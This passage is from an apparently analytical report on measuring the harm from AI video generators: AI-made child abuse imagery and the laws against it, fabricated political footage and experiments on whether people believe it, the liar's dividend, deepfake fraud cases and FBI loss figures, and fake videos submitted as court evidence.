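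These figures reflect what happens to identifiable children better than counts of forum images do. But a "fake" here can be made with any editing tool, and analysts confirm that the image is illegal without necessarily establishing how it was made. The figures do not separate videos from stills. The number of reports will also rise if more children hear about the service. If the question about fakes was not on the form for all of 2025, that year's total is too low and the growth looks faster than it was.

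Surveys reach children who never contact a helpline. In the study with the largest figure, UNICEF, the child protection network ECPAT and Interpol estimated that at least 1.2 million children across 11 countries had their images turned into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. In some of the countries, this was 1 child in 25. The total is about 150 times the number of AI-made items that the foundation found worldwide in 2025. The two figures hardly overlap, because hotlines are unlikely to receive fakes that classmates share on their phones, and children are unlikely to know if their pictures circulate on hidden forums.

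A survey can also underestimate the harm, because some children will not admit to something that shames them, or overestimate it, because others answer yes by mistake. Mistaken yes answers matter a lot when the experience is rare. If 3% of children are victims and all say so, and 1% of the rest wrongly answer yes, the survey will show about 4%, and about a quarter of the yes answers will be mistaken.

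Estimates depend just as much on the wording of the question. The UK Safer Internet Centre found in 2026 that 12% of 13- to 17-year-olds had seen people their age use AI to make sexual pictures or videos of others, and that 60% of young people worried that someone would make inappropriate images of them. Neither number measures how many young people were victims. If one boy in a school of 1,000 pupils makes a fake of one girl and shows it to 120 others, 12% of the pupils are witnesses but only one is a victim. Comparing that 12% with UNICEF's 1 in 25 therefore doesn't show that British children are three times as likely to be victims.

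None of these figures include adults. The foundation deals only with material showing children, Report Remove takes reports only from under-18s, and the UNICEF study asked about children. South Korea's case shows that adults are victims too, so an estimate of total harm based only on these sources will be too low.

### Estimating what a new model adds

If a hotline's count of AI-generated abuse videos doubles in the months after a company releases a video generator, the cause may be the new model, another company's release, analysts searching a new forum, or better reporting. The best evidence that new models matter is the timing of the jump in 2025, when several open-weight video models came out and analysts saw offenders start using them immediately. Even so, the Internet Watch Foundation says only that the new models may have contributed.

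Analysts can rarely tell from the material itself which model produced it. Metadata sometimes names the software, but people can remove it. In January 2026, analysts found 16 images that a forum user said he had made with xAI's Grok Imagine. Three were illegal under UK law, and the foundation could not confirm which tool had produced them. The developer of a hosted model has better evidence because it can check its records of requests and outputs. But most offenders the foundation observes prefer to run models on their own computers, and nobody has such records for those models.

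Surveys are too imprecise to detect the effect of one release. Suppose researchers survey 1,000 children before the release and another 1,000 after it, and the share of victims rises from 4% to 5%. That would be a large increase in harm, but the one-point difference is about the size of the standard error, so chance could easily explain it. The researchers would need nearly 7,000 children in each survey to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Even then, it would be unclear which model caused it.

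The hotline's figures are therefore most useful to a developer as evidence of the kind of misuse to expect. They show that offenders take up new video tools within months, that they start from photographs of real children, and that the targets are overwhelmingly girls. Surveys give a rough idea of how many children are affected. To estimate the harm its own model would add, a developer also has to test whether the model makes such abuse easier than existing tools do, and the law restricts how it can run that test.

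### The criminal law

In the UK, making, possessing or distributing realistic AI-made sexual imagery of children is a crime under the same 1978 Act that covers photographs. A 2009 Act covers possession of cartoons and other unrealistic images. The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which received Royal Assent on 29 April, also makes it an offence to adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a generator of child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* says the offence applies across the UK, and Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* (2026) says it applies to companies as well as individuals. In January, Liz Kendall, then Technology Secretary, said it targeted models "trained or adapted" to make such material. A video generator that someone has retrained for this purpose fits that description, but a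 general-purpose one does not obviously fit it.

Lawyers and commentators differ on when the Act takes effect. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) gives 29 June 2026, while Dave (2026), in *What does the Crime and Policing Act 2026 mean for schools*, describes staggered dates that the government will set. Both may be right, since parts of an Act often start at different times. By October, Pandey was describing the ban on adapting and distributing such models as existing law. The same month, the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on parallel offences for nudification tools, which make fake nude pictures of people.

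The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created offences of making a purported intimate image of an adult or asking someone else to make one. Digital Policy Alert's *Data (Use and Access) Act including new intimate image-related offences* notes that the Act left the start date to later regulations. In January 2026, Kendall said she had sped up work to bring the ban into force.

As of March 2026, 45 US states had laws against AI-made or computer-edited child sexual abuse material, by the Internet Watch Foundation's count, but no federal law specifically banned AI models made to produce it. Federal prosecutors can use child abuse material laws when an image shows a real child, and obscenity law when it is entirely generated. A district court has held that the Constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-made material, though not its production.

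In March, the European Union had no uniform ban on AI-made abuse material. Negotiators were working on a directive that would criminalise it, but member states' governments wanted an exemption for personal use. The foundation was still pressing for EU action in October, in *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found* (2026). In February 2025, Europol coordinated 25 arrests over a group that distributed wholly AI-generated abuse material, and said the lack of national laws had made the investigation exceptionally difficult. South Korea has gone further than most countries on sexual deepfakes of people of any age. After the 2024 cases, it criminalised possessing or viewing them, and raised the sentence for making and sharing them to seven years.

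These laws also apply to developers who test whether their model can produce such material. A tester who succeeds, even by accident, may have committed a crime. In November 2025, the UK government proposed a legal defence that would let developers and designated bodies, such as the foundation, run these tests. Without such a defence, developers can't red-team a model by trying to generate child abuse material.

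## Estimating the harm from fabricated news and political footage

A fake clip of a missile strike or of a minister announcing a new tax, unlike a sexual deepfake, does most of its harm by misleading people. That harm depends on how much such footage circulates, how many people see it, how many believe it, and what they think or do differently afterwards. A high figure for one of these doesn't imply a high figure for the next. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) describes a fake video from October 2025 in which the Conservative MP George Freeman appeared to announce that he was joining Reform UK, a rival party. It got only about 2,000 views online but came up at Prime Minister's Questions in Parliament that December.

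### How much circulates

Nobody counts fabricated news clips across the whole internet. The best ongoing record comes from Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X write corrections to posts they consider misleading. X displays a note under the post once enough raters from different political sides agree that the note is helpful.

Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, searched the 1.8 million notes that marked a post as misleading between January 2021 and January 2026 for words such as "clip" and "footage". They could still retrieve the post for 86,131 notes about video. They used keywords and a language model to sort these notes by whether the video was real footage with a misleading caption, edited footage or AI-generated footage. When they checked a sample of the videos by hand, they agreed with the labels about nine times in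 ten.

| Videos on X that drew a note | Real footage, misleading caption | Edited footage | AI-generated footage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of notes | 75.6% | 9.3% | 12.8% |
| Share of viral posts divided by share of all posts | 0.97 | 1.13 | 1.25 |
| Median hours until the first note | 9.1 | 9.8 | 11.3 |
| Posts with a note on which raters agreed | 29.5% | 29.9% | 36.2% |

Real footage with a misleading caption is by far the largest group. Anyone can post an old clip of an explosion as today's news without a generator, so withholding a model would not affect three-quarters of the misleading video in this record. But AI-generated video is growing fastest, and notes about it jumped after OpenAI released Sora 2 and Google released Veo 3.1 in the autumn of 2025. The 12.8% share is an average over the whole period, so the share at the end was probably higher. The timing suggests that new generators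 add to the supply, but X's users may also have looked harder for AI video once Sora was in the news.

A fake that fools every contributor never gets a note, so the count probably leaves out the most convincing clips. It also leaves out other platforms, private messages, and posts that X or their authors removed.

British fact-checkers have seen a similar rise. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues collected 112 articles that the charity Full Fact published between January 2025 and March 2026 about content that AI had, or might have, made or altered. These made up 24% of everything Full Fact checked in that period, up from 8% a year earlier. But Full Fact was certain that AI was involved in only 33 of the 112 cases, and almost certain in another 13. Those 46 cases made up about 10% of everything it checked. Full Fact also picks claims that are spreading widely or could hurt people, so its articles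 aren't a random sample of what circulates.

Of the 112 items, 66 were videos. In 21 of those, the suspected AI part was only the sound, often a voice imitating the then prime minister, Keir Starmer, over slides or muted real footage. A voice-cloning tool is enough to make these, so a video generator could have mattered only in the other 45. The fakes were also repetitive, with 30 of the 112 items announcing invented charges or new limits on personal freedom, such as a £750 fine for heating a home after 9 p.m. or a cap on how many flights a person may take.

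Counting every AI-made political clip would overstate the problem, because many aren't meant to fool anyone. In *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025) found that only a fraction of the political deepfakes they studied were deceptive.

### How many people see it

AI-generated video draws somewhat more attention than its numbers alone would predict. Chrysidis and colleagues called a post viral if its total likes, reposts and replies put it in the top 1% for that month, then divided each group's share of viral posts by its share of all posts. The ratio for AI video was 1.25, so if it made up 12% of the misleading videos in a month, it would make up about 15% of the viral ones. This advantage is modest, and the monthly figures vary widely because so few posts are in the top 1%. Viewers mostly just liked the AI videos, while miscaptioned footage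 prompted relatively more reposts and replies.

Corrections often come late or not at all. Half of the AI-generated videos took more than 11 hours to get their first note, and X displays a note only after raters agree on it. Just over a third of the AI videos ever had a note displayed. That is still a higher share than for miscaptioned footage, perhaps because contributors can point to visible mistakes in a generated clip. If so, the difference will shrink as those mistakes disappear.

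In the UK dataset, 22 of the 112 items got at least a million views. The true number is probably higher, because platforms restrict researchers' access to audience data. But by Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues' criteria, more than half of the 22 had little or no potential to do harm. One was a picture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, being led from a plane in American custody. The picture was fake, but the US really had seized him, so people who believed it were wrong only about the details.

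### Cases from 2026

The war with Iran produced both fakes and disputes over real events. In March, Full Fact debunked a picture that seemed to show Iranian soldiers leading captured Americans away from a crashed US stealth bomber. One of the soldiers had three hands. Full Fact also debunked a picture of a satellite that Iran had supposedly shot down, pointing out that governments and private companies would have detected the debris.

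The more serious dispute was about a real attack in February, when a Tomahawk cruise missile hit an Iranian elementary school and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. President Trump at first suggested that another country might have fired it. Iran then released video as evidence that the missile was American, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026). The war had already produced many fakes, so anyone weighing that evidence first had to decide whether the video was genuine.

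An altered record of a real event can be harder to refute than a record of an invented event, because the real event happened. In January, US security forces shot a protester, Alex Pretti, in Minneapolis. A retired general who had once led US Special Operations Command shared an AI-altered image of the shooting, and his post alone got more than nine million views. The image was a still, but video editing tools can now make the same kind of change to footage.

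People mostly make fake disaster videos to get attention. *AI's latest problem is deepfake disaster content for farming engagement* (Vargas, 2026) reports that AI-generated videos of disasters in Venezuela and China circulated in July alongside recycled real ones. The previous autumn, a fake video of Hurricane Melissa from above passed a million views. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues judged it harmless because the people who believed it had no way or no reason to act on it. That is fair for viewers in Britain, but a false clip about where a storm or flood has reached could mislead residents deciding whether to leave.

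In October, the detection company Copyleaks found TikTok videos that altered real footage of arrests, apparently filmed for reality television, so that police officers seemed to kiss and grope the people in handcuffs. Dupré (2026), in *Grotesque Engagement Farmers Are Using AI to Manipulate Real Arrest Footage*, reported that the makers put the altered part before a longer video of the arrest, probably to keep people watching. Some clips disclosed the use of AI and carried a disclaimer about entertainment, but disclosure does little for the people in the footage, who never agreed to appear in a sexual scene. TikTok removed the examples Dupré flagged. The case shows that developers need more than filters on text requests if users can upload real footage of strangers and alter it.

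### How many people believe it

A fake video adds to deception only if more people believe it than would have believed the same lie in writing. Barari, Lucas and Munger tested this in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (2025), using fakes they made with industry partners and a professional actor. They showed 5,724 Americans an imitation of a Facebook feed with real stories about the 2020 Democratic presidential primary. Some feeds also included an invented scandal about one of the candidates, Elizabeth Warren, as a deepfake video, a sound recording or text. The video deceived 42% of the people who saw it, the same share as the text, and the recording deceived 44%, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* (2024).

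In a second experiment, the same people tried to pick out the deepfakes in a feed of eight news videos. Their success depended heavily on what the fake showed. Only 21% identified a clip in which Hillary Clinton criticised her opponent's tax plan, while 89% identified one in which Trump announced his resignation before the election. An implausible scandal gives viewers a reason to doubt the video, so the fakes most likely to succeed show politicians saying something ordinary.

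The experiments date from autumn 2020, when fakes had flaws that made them easier to spot. In another test of older fakes, the MIT Media Lab asked almost 6,000 people which of 32 political speeches were real. They were right 57% of the time from the text alone, 66% from video with subtitles, and 82% from video with sound, according to The Next Web's *Deepfakes study finds doctored text is more deceptive than phony video*. Seeing and hearing the speaker exposes current fakes far less often than it exposed those, since viewers now miss about half of the clips from the better generators.

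Real footage shows how convincing a flawless fake could be. *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with 7,609 Americans and 72 genuine clips, one using political advertisements and the other popular videos about COVID-19. For each clip, people watched the video, read a detailed transcript or got nothing, then rated, for example, how sure they were that Senator Bernie Sanders had actually said that public college should be free. Video raised belief by 0.26 standard deviations over the transcript in the first experiment and by 0.28 in the second, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of belief to about the 60th. Because the clips were real, this result doesn't go out of date as generators improve. A fake that viewers can't tell from camera footage should have about the same advantage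 over text, though the flawed fakes of 2020 did not.

The most recent experiment suggests that some fakes can already pass as real. In *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security*, Amacher, Banner and colleagues (2026) showed each of 632 Americans one video, either real or AI-generated, that argued for or against a fictional ballot measure on housing assistance. Students had made the fakes with publicly available tools, and nobody told the participants beforehand that they might see one. Afterwards, 58.7% of those who watched a fake thought it was real, and 16.4% thought it was a deepfake.

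Across the real and fake videos, 19.3% of the answers were "deepfake". If half of the participants saw each kind, about 22% of those who watched a real video called it a deepfake, compared with 16.4% of those who watched a fake. The difference is small enough to be chance, and there is no sign that viewers could tell the two apart. However, the fakes showed a person making an argument, which is easier to generate than a riot or a battle.

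### What it changes

Believing that an event happened doesn't necessarily change people's opinions. Wittenberg and colleagues also asked people how much they agreed with each clip's message, such as the view that public college should be free. Video increased agreement by only 0.08 standard deviations more than the transcript did in one experiment and 0.11 in the other, which would move an average person to about the 53rd or 54th percentile. The transcript increased agreement by 0.07 and 0.14 compared with seeing nothing. Across all 72 clips, the largest effect of video on agreement was smaller than its smallest effect on belief.

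These experiments made everyone watch or read, so they didn't test whether video attracts more attention than text in a feed. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News' *Is watching believing?* that people scrolling through a feed may be more likely to stop for a video. If so, a small effect per viewer could add up because more people would see the message.

Amacher and colleagues report that their fake videos influenced voters as effectively as real ones, but the experiment shows little more than that the two didn't differ greatly. With roughly 316 people watching each kind of video, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations, which is two to three times the gap that Wittenberg and colleagues found between video and text. It also scored influence by how far each answer moved in either direction, so somebody who turned against the measure after watching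 an argument for it counted as influenced, as did somebody who answered carelessly the second time. Because the real and generated speakers delivered the same arguments, the result applies more to artificial spokespeople than to fabricated events.

Another experiment with AI video had a result consistent with Wittenberg's on persuasion. *Let's Get Reel* (2026) compared an AI-generated video about international relations with a long text, the same kind of text with AI images, and a short written summary. The video was expected to provoke the strongest emotions, but it did not.

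Fabricated scandals are meant to damage a person's reputation, which may be easier than changing opinions about policy. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) tested fakes with 2,085 people and found that videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal did substantial damage to reputations, while text-only fakes did not. This contradicts Barari and colleagues, who found that the fake videos lowered opinions of Warren only slightly more than the same story in sound or text, a difference that could have been chance. The results may differ partly because Warren was a national candidate and many participants already had a view of her.

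Deepfakes can hurt a politician's reputation even when viewers doubt they are real. In 2021, the communication researcher Michael Hameleers and colleagues showed more than 3,000 people in the US and the Netherlands either a genuine political speech or a deepfake. In the American fake, Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the people who had stormed the Capitol. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reports that participants found the fakes much less believable than the genuine speeches but still thought less of the politicians afterwards. The drop was largest among the politicians' own supporters. It had mostly faded by the end of the week, and participants' views on the issues did not change.

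The two studies also found different effects from corrections. In Dan's experiment, fact-checks by journalists reduced the damage. In the study by Hameleers and colleagues, fact-checks made people believe the fake even less but did not repair the politician's reputation, and a media literacy warning beforehand had almost no effect.

If the damage fades within days, a fake does the most harm just before the vote. Suppose a fake scandal reaches 10% of voters in the last few days of a campaign and makes 2% of those voters switch sides. Then 0.2% of all voters switch, which shrinks the gap between the candidates by 0.4 percentage points. That would change the result only in a very close race, and the same fake released a month earlier might have changed nothing.

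Averages can also hide rare cases in which one person's false belief is enough to cause serious harm. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues cite a report from December 2025 that an African leader contacted the French president, Emmanuel Macron, after an AI-generated video convinced him that there had been a coup in France. An experiment with several thousand people couldn't measure the chance of such a mistake.

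The UK researchers judged separately whether each item was false in a way that mattered, whether enough people believed it, and whether those people could and might act on it. They also required evidence that similar claims had done similar harm before. Of the 112 items, 46 passed. Of the 66 that failed, 24 failed because too few people believed them, 19 because the topic was trivial and 17 because they were only narrowly inaccurate. Passing meant only that an item had the potential for harm, not that anyone had observed harm from it. Because the method requires a precedent, it could also miss a kind of harm that only realistic video makes possible.

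### The liar's dividend

Fakes can also do damage by making it easier to dismiss real footage as fake, a benefit to liars that the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named the liar's dividend. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) gives the example of a commander who is shown giving an unlawful order and says that someone cloned his voice. The excuse may help him even if it doesn't fully persuade anyone.

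*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the dividend as a probability, namely the chance that a viewer assigns to a genuine recording being fake. In the simplest case, this equals p, the share of such recordings that the viewer believes to be fabricated. Now suppose that some cameras sign their recordings in a way that forgers can't copy, and that a share s of genuine recordings still has no signature. The dividend on an unsigned recording is then

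p / [p + (1 − p)s]

If p is 10% and nobody signs their recordings, s is 1 and the dividend is 10%. If four in five genuine recordings are signed, s is 0.2 and the dividend on unsigned recordings rises to about 36%. Signing protects the people who do it but makes it easier to dismiss a witness whose old phone can't sign recordings. The dividend also depends on how common people think fakes are, whether or not they are right.

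*Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports several experiments in which politicians could gain support by falsely claiming that a real scandal was fake. The tactic worked across the political spectrum, but it was less convincing against video evidence than against a text report. The paper describes the situation in May 2024, when generated video was much easier to recognise, so this difference may not have lasted.

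Evidence from Sudan's civil war shows that a denial can fail badly when people distrust the person making it. Mohamed (2025), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, classified about 105 of the most-liked comments under each of two posts on X. In the first post, from July 2023, the politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that a leaked recording of him was made with AI. The recording was genuine, and 91.4% of the comments rejected his post, while 1.9% accepted it. The second post, from March 2024, shared an AI-made recording in which the army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, appeared to discuss an attack on civilians. Of the comments on that post, 82.1% distrusted it and 9.4% trusted it, but the distrust was mostly because of who had shared the post or because it clashed with the commenters' politics, and only about a tenth of their reasons concerned AI.

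Commenters who rejected Ardol's excuse most often argued that the recording, with its inside jokes, local slang and overlapping voices, was too complex for the AI of the time. That argument gets weaker as generators improve. The sample is small, both recordings were audio only, and the most-liked comments reflect each account's audience more than the Sudanese public.

In another Sudanese case, which involved video, the doubt persisted. Early in the war, supporters of the army falsely claimed that Hemedti, the leader of the rival paramilitary force, was dead and that footage of him alive was AI-generated. In a survey by the fact-checking organisation Beam Reports, 378 people had seen a video of him after the rumour began, and 47.4% of them thought it was fake or weren't sure. Many people wanted Hemedti dead, whereas few wanted to believe Ardol. Mohamed concludes that in Sudan, where deepfakes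 are still rare, false allegations of AI use are a larger part of the problem.

Americans show the same pattern with real footage. The experiment by Barari and colleagues included a genuine leaked clip of Barack Obama hinting at a deal with Russia's president after the election, which 50% of Republicans but only 20% of Democrats believed was real. Similarly, 58% of Democrats believed that a real clip of Trump urging caution about COVID-19 was authentic, compared with 81% of Republicans. This was in 2020, so people didn't need realistic generators to dismiss footage they disliked. Better generators make it more plausible to claim that real footage is fake. *Seeing Is Not Believing* also found that watching realistic AI videos can lower people's confidence in the authentic ones they watch next.

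### The alarmed and the sceptical readings

The case for alarm rests mainly on how widely fakes circulate and how often people believe them. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that half of the widely viewed content on the internet is fake, according to CBS News. Amacher and colleagues call the threat to elections immense, largely because their participants couldn't recognise the fakes. The number of notes on AI video is rising quickly, and tests with current generators suggest that viewers are losing the ability to spot fakes. But neither the notes nor the tests measure how many votes or decisions a fake changes.

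Sceptics rely mostly on evidence that fakes have small measured effects on attitudes, that these effects often fade, and that text achieves much of the same. Tech Policy Press' *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* argues from 24 randomised trials with more than 33,000 participants that AI-written text poses the greater risk of persuasion. It also argues that people are getting harder to fool with images, but its examples are crude fakes such as seven-fingered hands, and the recent tests of video contradict it. The sceptics' other strong point is that most misleading video in circulation is real footage with a false caption.

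Each reading could be right about its own question, since viewers may be unable to recognise fakes and still rarely change their minds because of them. In that case, the larger harm may be the liar's dividend, which doesn't depend on anyone believing a fake. It would grow when people overestimate the number of fakes. A viewer who applied Farid's estimate to every unsigned recording would put the chance that a genuine one is fake at 50%, five times the figure in the earlier example.

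The main disagreement is whether results from 2020 and 2021 still hold. The fake video of Warren deceived no more people than text did. If that was because it looked slightly wrong, a realistic video should now deceive more people than text, by roughly the margin Wittenberg and colleagues found for real footage. If people judge a scandal mostly by whether it fits their politics, realism will matter much less. A developer could test this before release by repeating the Warren experiment, presenting the same invented story as text, audio and video from the new model. The difference between the video and text results would be a direct estimate of how much deception the model adds.

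## Estimating the harm from impersonation and false evidence

A fake video of a particular person may need only one viewer to do serious damage, if that viewer can move money or decide a lawsuit, whereas a fabricated news clip usually needs a large audience. Fakes of particular people do harm in three main settings. On a live video call, a fraudster poses as someone the victim trusts and responds in real time. In a recorded advertisement, a faked celebrity recommends an investment to thousands of strangers, and the scam can make money even if only a few believe it. In blackmail or defamation, the fake shows a private person doing something shameful, and its maker either demands money to keep it hidden or publishes it to hurt that person. People have also begun to offer fakes to courts as evidence.

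### Fraud on live calls

The first widely known case involved Arup, a British engineering firm. In mid-January 2024, a finance employee in its Hong Kong office received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. He then joined a video conference with what he took to be the officer and other colleagues, and over a week he sent HK$200 million ($25.6 million) to five bank accounts in 15 transfers, according to the South China Morning Post. Police learned of the fraud on 29 January, Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reported, but Arup did not identify itself as the victim until May. It confirmed that "fake voices and images were used", according to Computing's *Deepfake fraud costs engineering giant Arup £20m*.

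The employee was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside, Fortune (2024) reported. This is the best reason to think that the video helped deceive him, because a message alone had not convinced him. But it is one man's experience, and a phone call imitating the right voice might have worked as well.

A fraud about four times the size of the Arup fraud seems to have worked without video. In February 2026, the chairman of Fideuram, the private bank of Italy's Intesa Sanpaolo, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Intesa's chief executive. A caller then confirmed the request in the cloned voice of a senior lawyer, and the chairman had his staff send €95 million ($108 million) abroad, according to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), whose sources mention no video. In 2025, fraudsters used the cloned voice of an Italian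 minister to get nearly €1 million from the businessman Massimo Moratti, who later got it back.

On 5 November 2026, federal prosecutors in New York announced charges against three men over a scheme that allegedly took about $129 million. According to the indictment, as described in ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), an employee would get an email in the chief executive's name about a confidential deal, then a phone or video call in which AI mimicked the executive's voice "and sometimes the image". A supposed outside lawyer then told the employee where to send the money. The group allegedly targeted thousands of companies, and its victims included hospital systems, a bank and a pet food maker. According to Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026), no court has tried the charges, and prosecutors didn't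 name the AI tools in their announcement.

Much of the alleged method is old. One defendant had a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call". *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an email to an employee of a New York investment bank that came with a nondisclosure agreement. The fake voice or face made the request believable, and the agreement kept anyone from checking it by giving the employee a reason not to ask a colleague.

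Fraudsters can also use a face the victim doesn't know. In October 2024, Hong Kong police broke up a ring whose scam began with a text from a woman who claimed to have the wrong number. Victims later saw her on video calls, with a face made by AI, and put money into a fake cryptocurrency platform. The ring took more than $46 million, according to *Deepfake Crypto Scams* (Stone, 2026). A rule requiring consent from real people would not stop this fraud if the face is invented.

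### Advertisements and private targets

The FBI's annual report on internet crime for 2025, which Stone quotes, describes investment schemes that use "AI-generated videos and voices of celebrities, CEOs, or trusted figures". The fakes often appear as polished endorsements on social media.

A fraudulent advertisement can make money even if nearly everybody recognizes it as fake. Suppose 100,000 people see a fake endorsement and one in 10,000 sends $5,000. The fraudster collects $50,000 from ten people, while a 15-second clip costs about a dollar to generate. Average detection rates are therefore a poor measure of this harm. A generator that fools a quarter of viewers may be good enough for this kind of fraud, and so may the older tools that fit new speech to existing footage of a celebrity.

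There is much less evidence on blackmail and defamation of private people, apart from the sexual deepfakes already discussed. The experiments on reputation tested fakes of politicians, about whom viewers already had opinions and whom journalists were ready to defend. A teacher or shopkeeper has neither advantage, so a fake could do more lasting damage, but the experiments didn't measure this. Judge Scott Schlegel of Louisiana has warned that someone could mislead a court deciding on a restraining order by faking threats with a cloned voice, without any video, according to TechSpot's *Judge dismisses lawsuit twice due to alleged deepfake video testimony*.

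### What the loss figures count

The FBI's 2025 report was the first to list AI-related losses separately. The totals below come from PPC Land, and the investment figures from iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

| Reported to the FBI in 2025 | Complaints that refer to AI | All complaints | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of complaints | 22,364 | 1,008,597 | 2.2% |
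| Total losses | $893 million | $20.9 billion | 4.3% |
| Losses to investment fraud | $632 million | $8.6 billion | 7.3% |
| All other losses | $261 million | $12.3 billion | 2.1% |

None of these figures isolates video. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) lists fake profiles, cloned voices, forged identity documents and bogus videos in the AI category, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* adds phishing emails. Victims therefore linked at most $893 million in losses to AI video, and possibly only a small part of that.

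The last row gives a rough upper limit on losses from fraud like the Arup case. The FBI counts most such fraud as business email compromise, in which criminals pose as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment. IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre, put losses from business email compromise at $3 billion in 2025. If all $261 million of the other AI-related losses came from this type of fraud, AI would have been involved in about 9% of that total.

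The count could be too low because it depends on victims mentioning AI, and a victim who never realises that a voice was cloned won't mention it. The FBI warns of an undercount. If only a third of AI-assisted losses were labelled as such, the true share would be about 13% rather than 4.3%. The count can also include fraud that involved no AI, since a complaint about a bogus AI trading program may mention AI even if the fraudster used none.

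Headline losses also tend to include money that was later recovered. Fideuram sent €95 million and recovered about €53 million, which leaves about €42 million. Reuters' sources put the missing sum at €36 million, and the €6 million difference is unexplained.

Even an accurate total of losses from frauds that used video deepfakes would overstate the harm caused by the video, since some of those frauds would have succeeded without it. Suppose criminals try to steal $1 million from each of 100 companies, and three would pay after a phone call but four after a video call. If the criminals used video calls, $4 million would be recorded as lost to video deepfakes, but the video would have caused only $1 million of that loss. A company could estimate this difference during security training by sending staff the same fake request by email, voice and video.

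Figures from companies that sell detection tools deserve more caution than the FBI's, because these companies earn more when customers are afraid. *Deepfake Financial Fraud* (2026), from the face recognition vendor CaraComp, presents the €95 million Fideuram loss alongside an explanation of how "a familiar face on a video call" fools people. Reuters mentions only a message and a phone call. Someone who read only CaraComp's version would count Fideuram as a video case, with a loss about four times Arup's.

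Estimates scaled up from surveys have another weakness, because a few very large losses account for most of the money lost to this kind of fraud. If a vendor surveys 500 companies and one of them has lost $25 million, that loss alone adds $50,000 to the average per company. Scaled up to 100,000 companies, it adds $5 billion to the estimate. Before using such a figure, a developer should find out how many victims it is based on, whether it includes failed attempts, and whether it combines voice and video fraud.

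### Fabricated testimony in California

In *Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield*, a landlord-tenant case in the Superior Court of California, two plaintiffs without a lawyer asked Judge Victoria Kolakowski to rule for them without a trial. Their exhibits included videos that appeared to show a witness testifying. Kolakowski noticed that the witness's face hardly moved and that the picture looped, according to EDRM, which quotes the ruling. She could compare these videos with a third of the same person that seemed real. She also found that the speech was monotone and "generally robotic" and that the mouth did not match the words, according to Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts*.

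The file's metadata gave her another reason for doubt. It named an iPhone 6 Plus running iOS 12.5.5, but Apple's own AI features arrived only with iOS 18 and required an iPhone 15 Pro, as eDiscovery Today (2025) reports. If the metadata was accurate, those features couldn't explain the oddities. At a hearing in June 2025, one plaintiff said that some of the witnesses in the suspect exhibits were dead or unreachable. Kolakowski dismissed the case on 9 September to penalize the plaintiffs for submitting false testimony, and refused in November to reconsider. Her finding also covered altered text messages, according to Mealey's *Judge Terminates Case Of Pro Se Plaintiffs She Says Submitted AI-Altered Evidence* (2025).

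The court caught these fakes because they were crude. Current generators match lips to speech and avoid obvious loops, and a more careful forger would not leave a real video for the court to compare with the fake. *Mendones* therefore shows that people will submit fake videos as evidence, but it can't show how often they succeed.

In a less visible case in Texas, fabricated recordings from a confidential informant led to a federal indictment. Prosecutors later had the case dismissed without giving a reason on the docket, and the fabrication came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, stresses that nobody has established that AI made the recordings, and found no sign in the public record that a forensic examination had exposed them.

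### The stalled rules on deepfake evidence

American federal courts require little proof that a video is authentic. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party offering a video needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party says it is. Testimony from someone who knows what the video shows can be enough, and the jury then decides whether to believe it. The law professors Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier argue that this system assumes people can tell real media from synthetic, or at least recognise when they can't, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026). That assumption looks weak, because viewers in recent tests failed to spot about 40 to 50% of generated clips.

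The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to these rules, decided in May 2026 not to act yet. It found few cases in which courts had faced possible deepfakes, and only 15 respondents to a survey of federal judges reported dealing with the issue. That number is weak evidence that deepfakes are rare in court, because judges can't report fakes they didn't detect. The committee learned of the Texas fabrication only because one judge mentioned it in a survey response.

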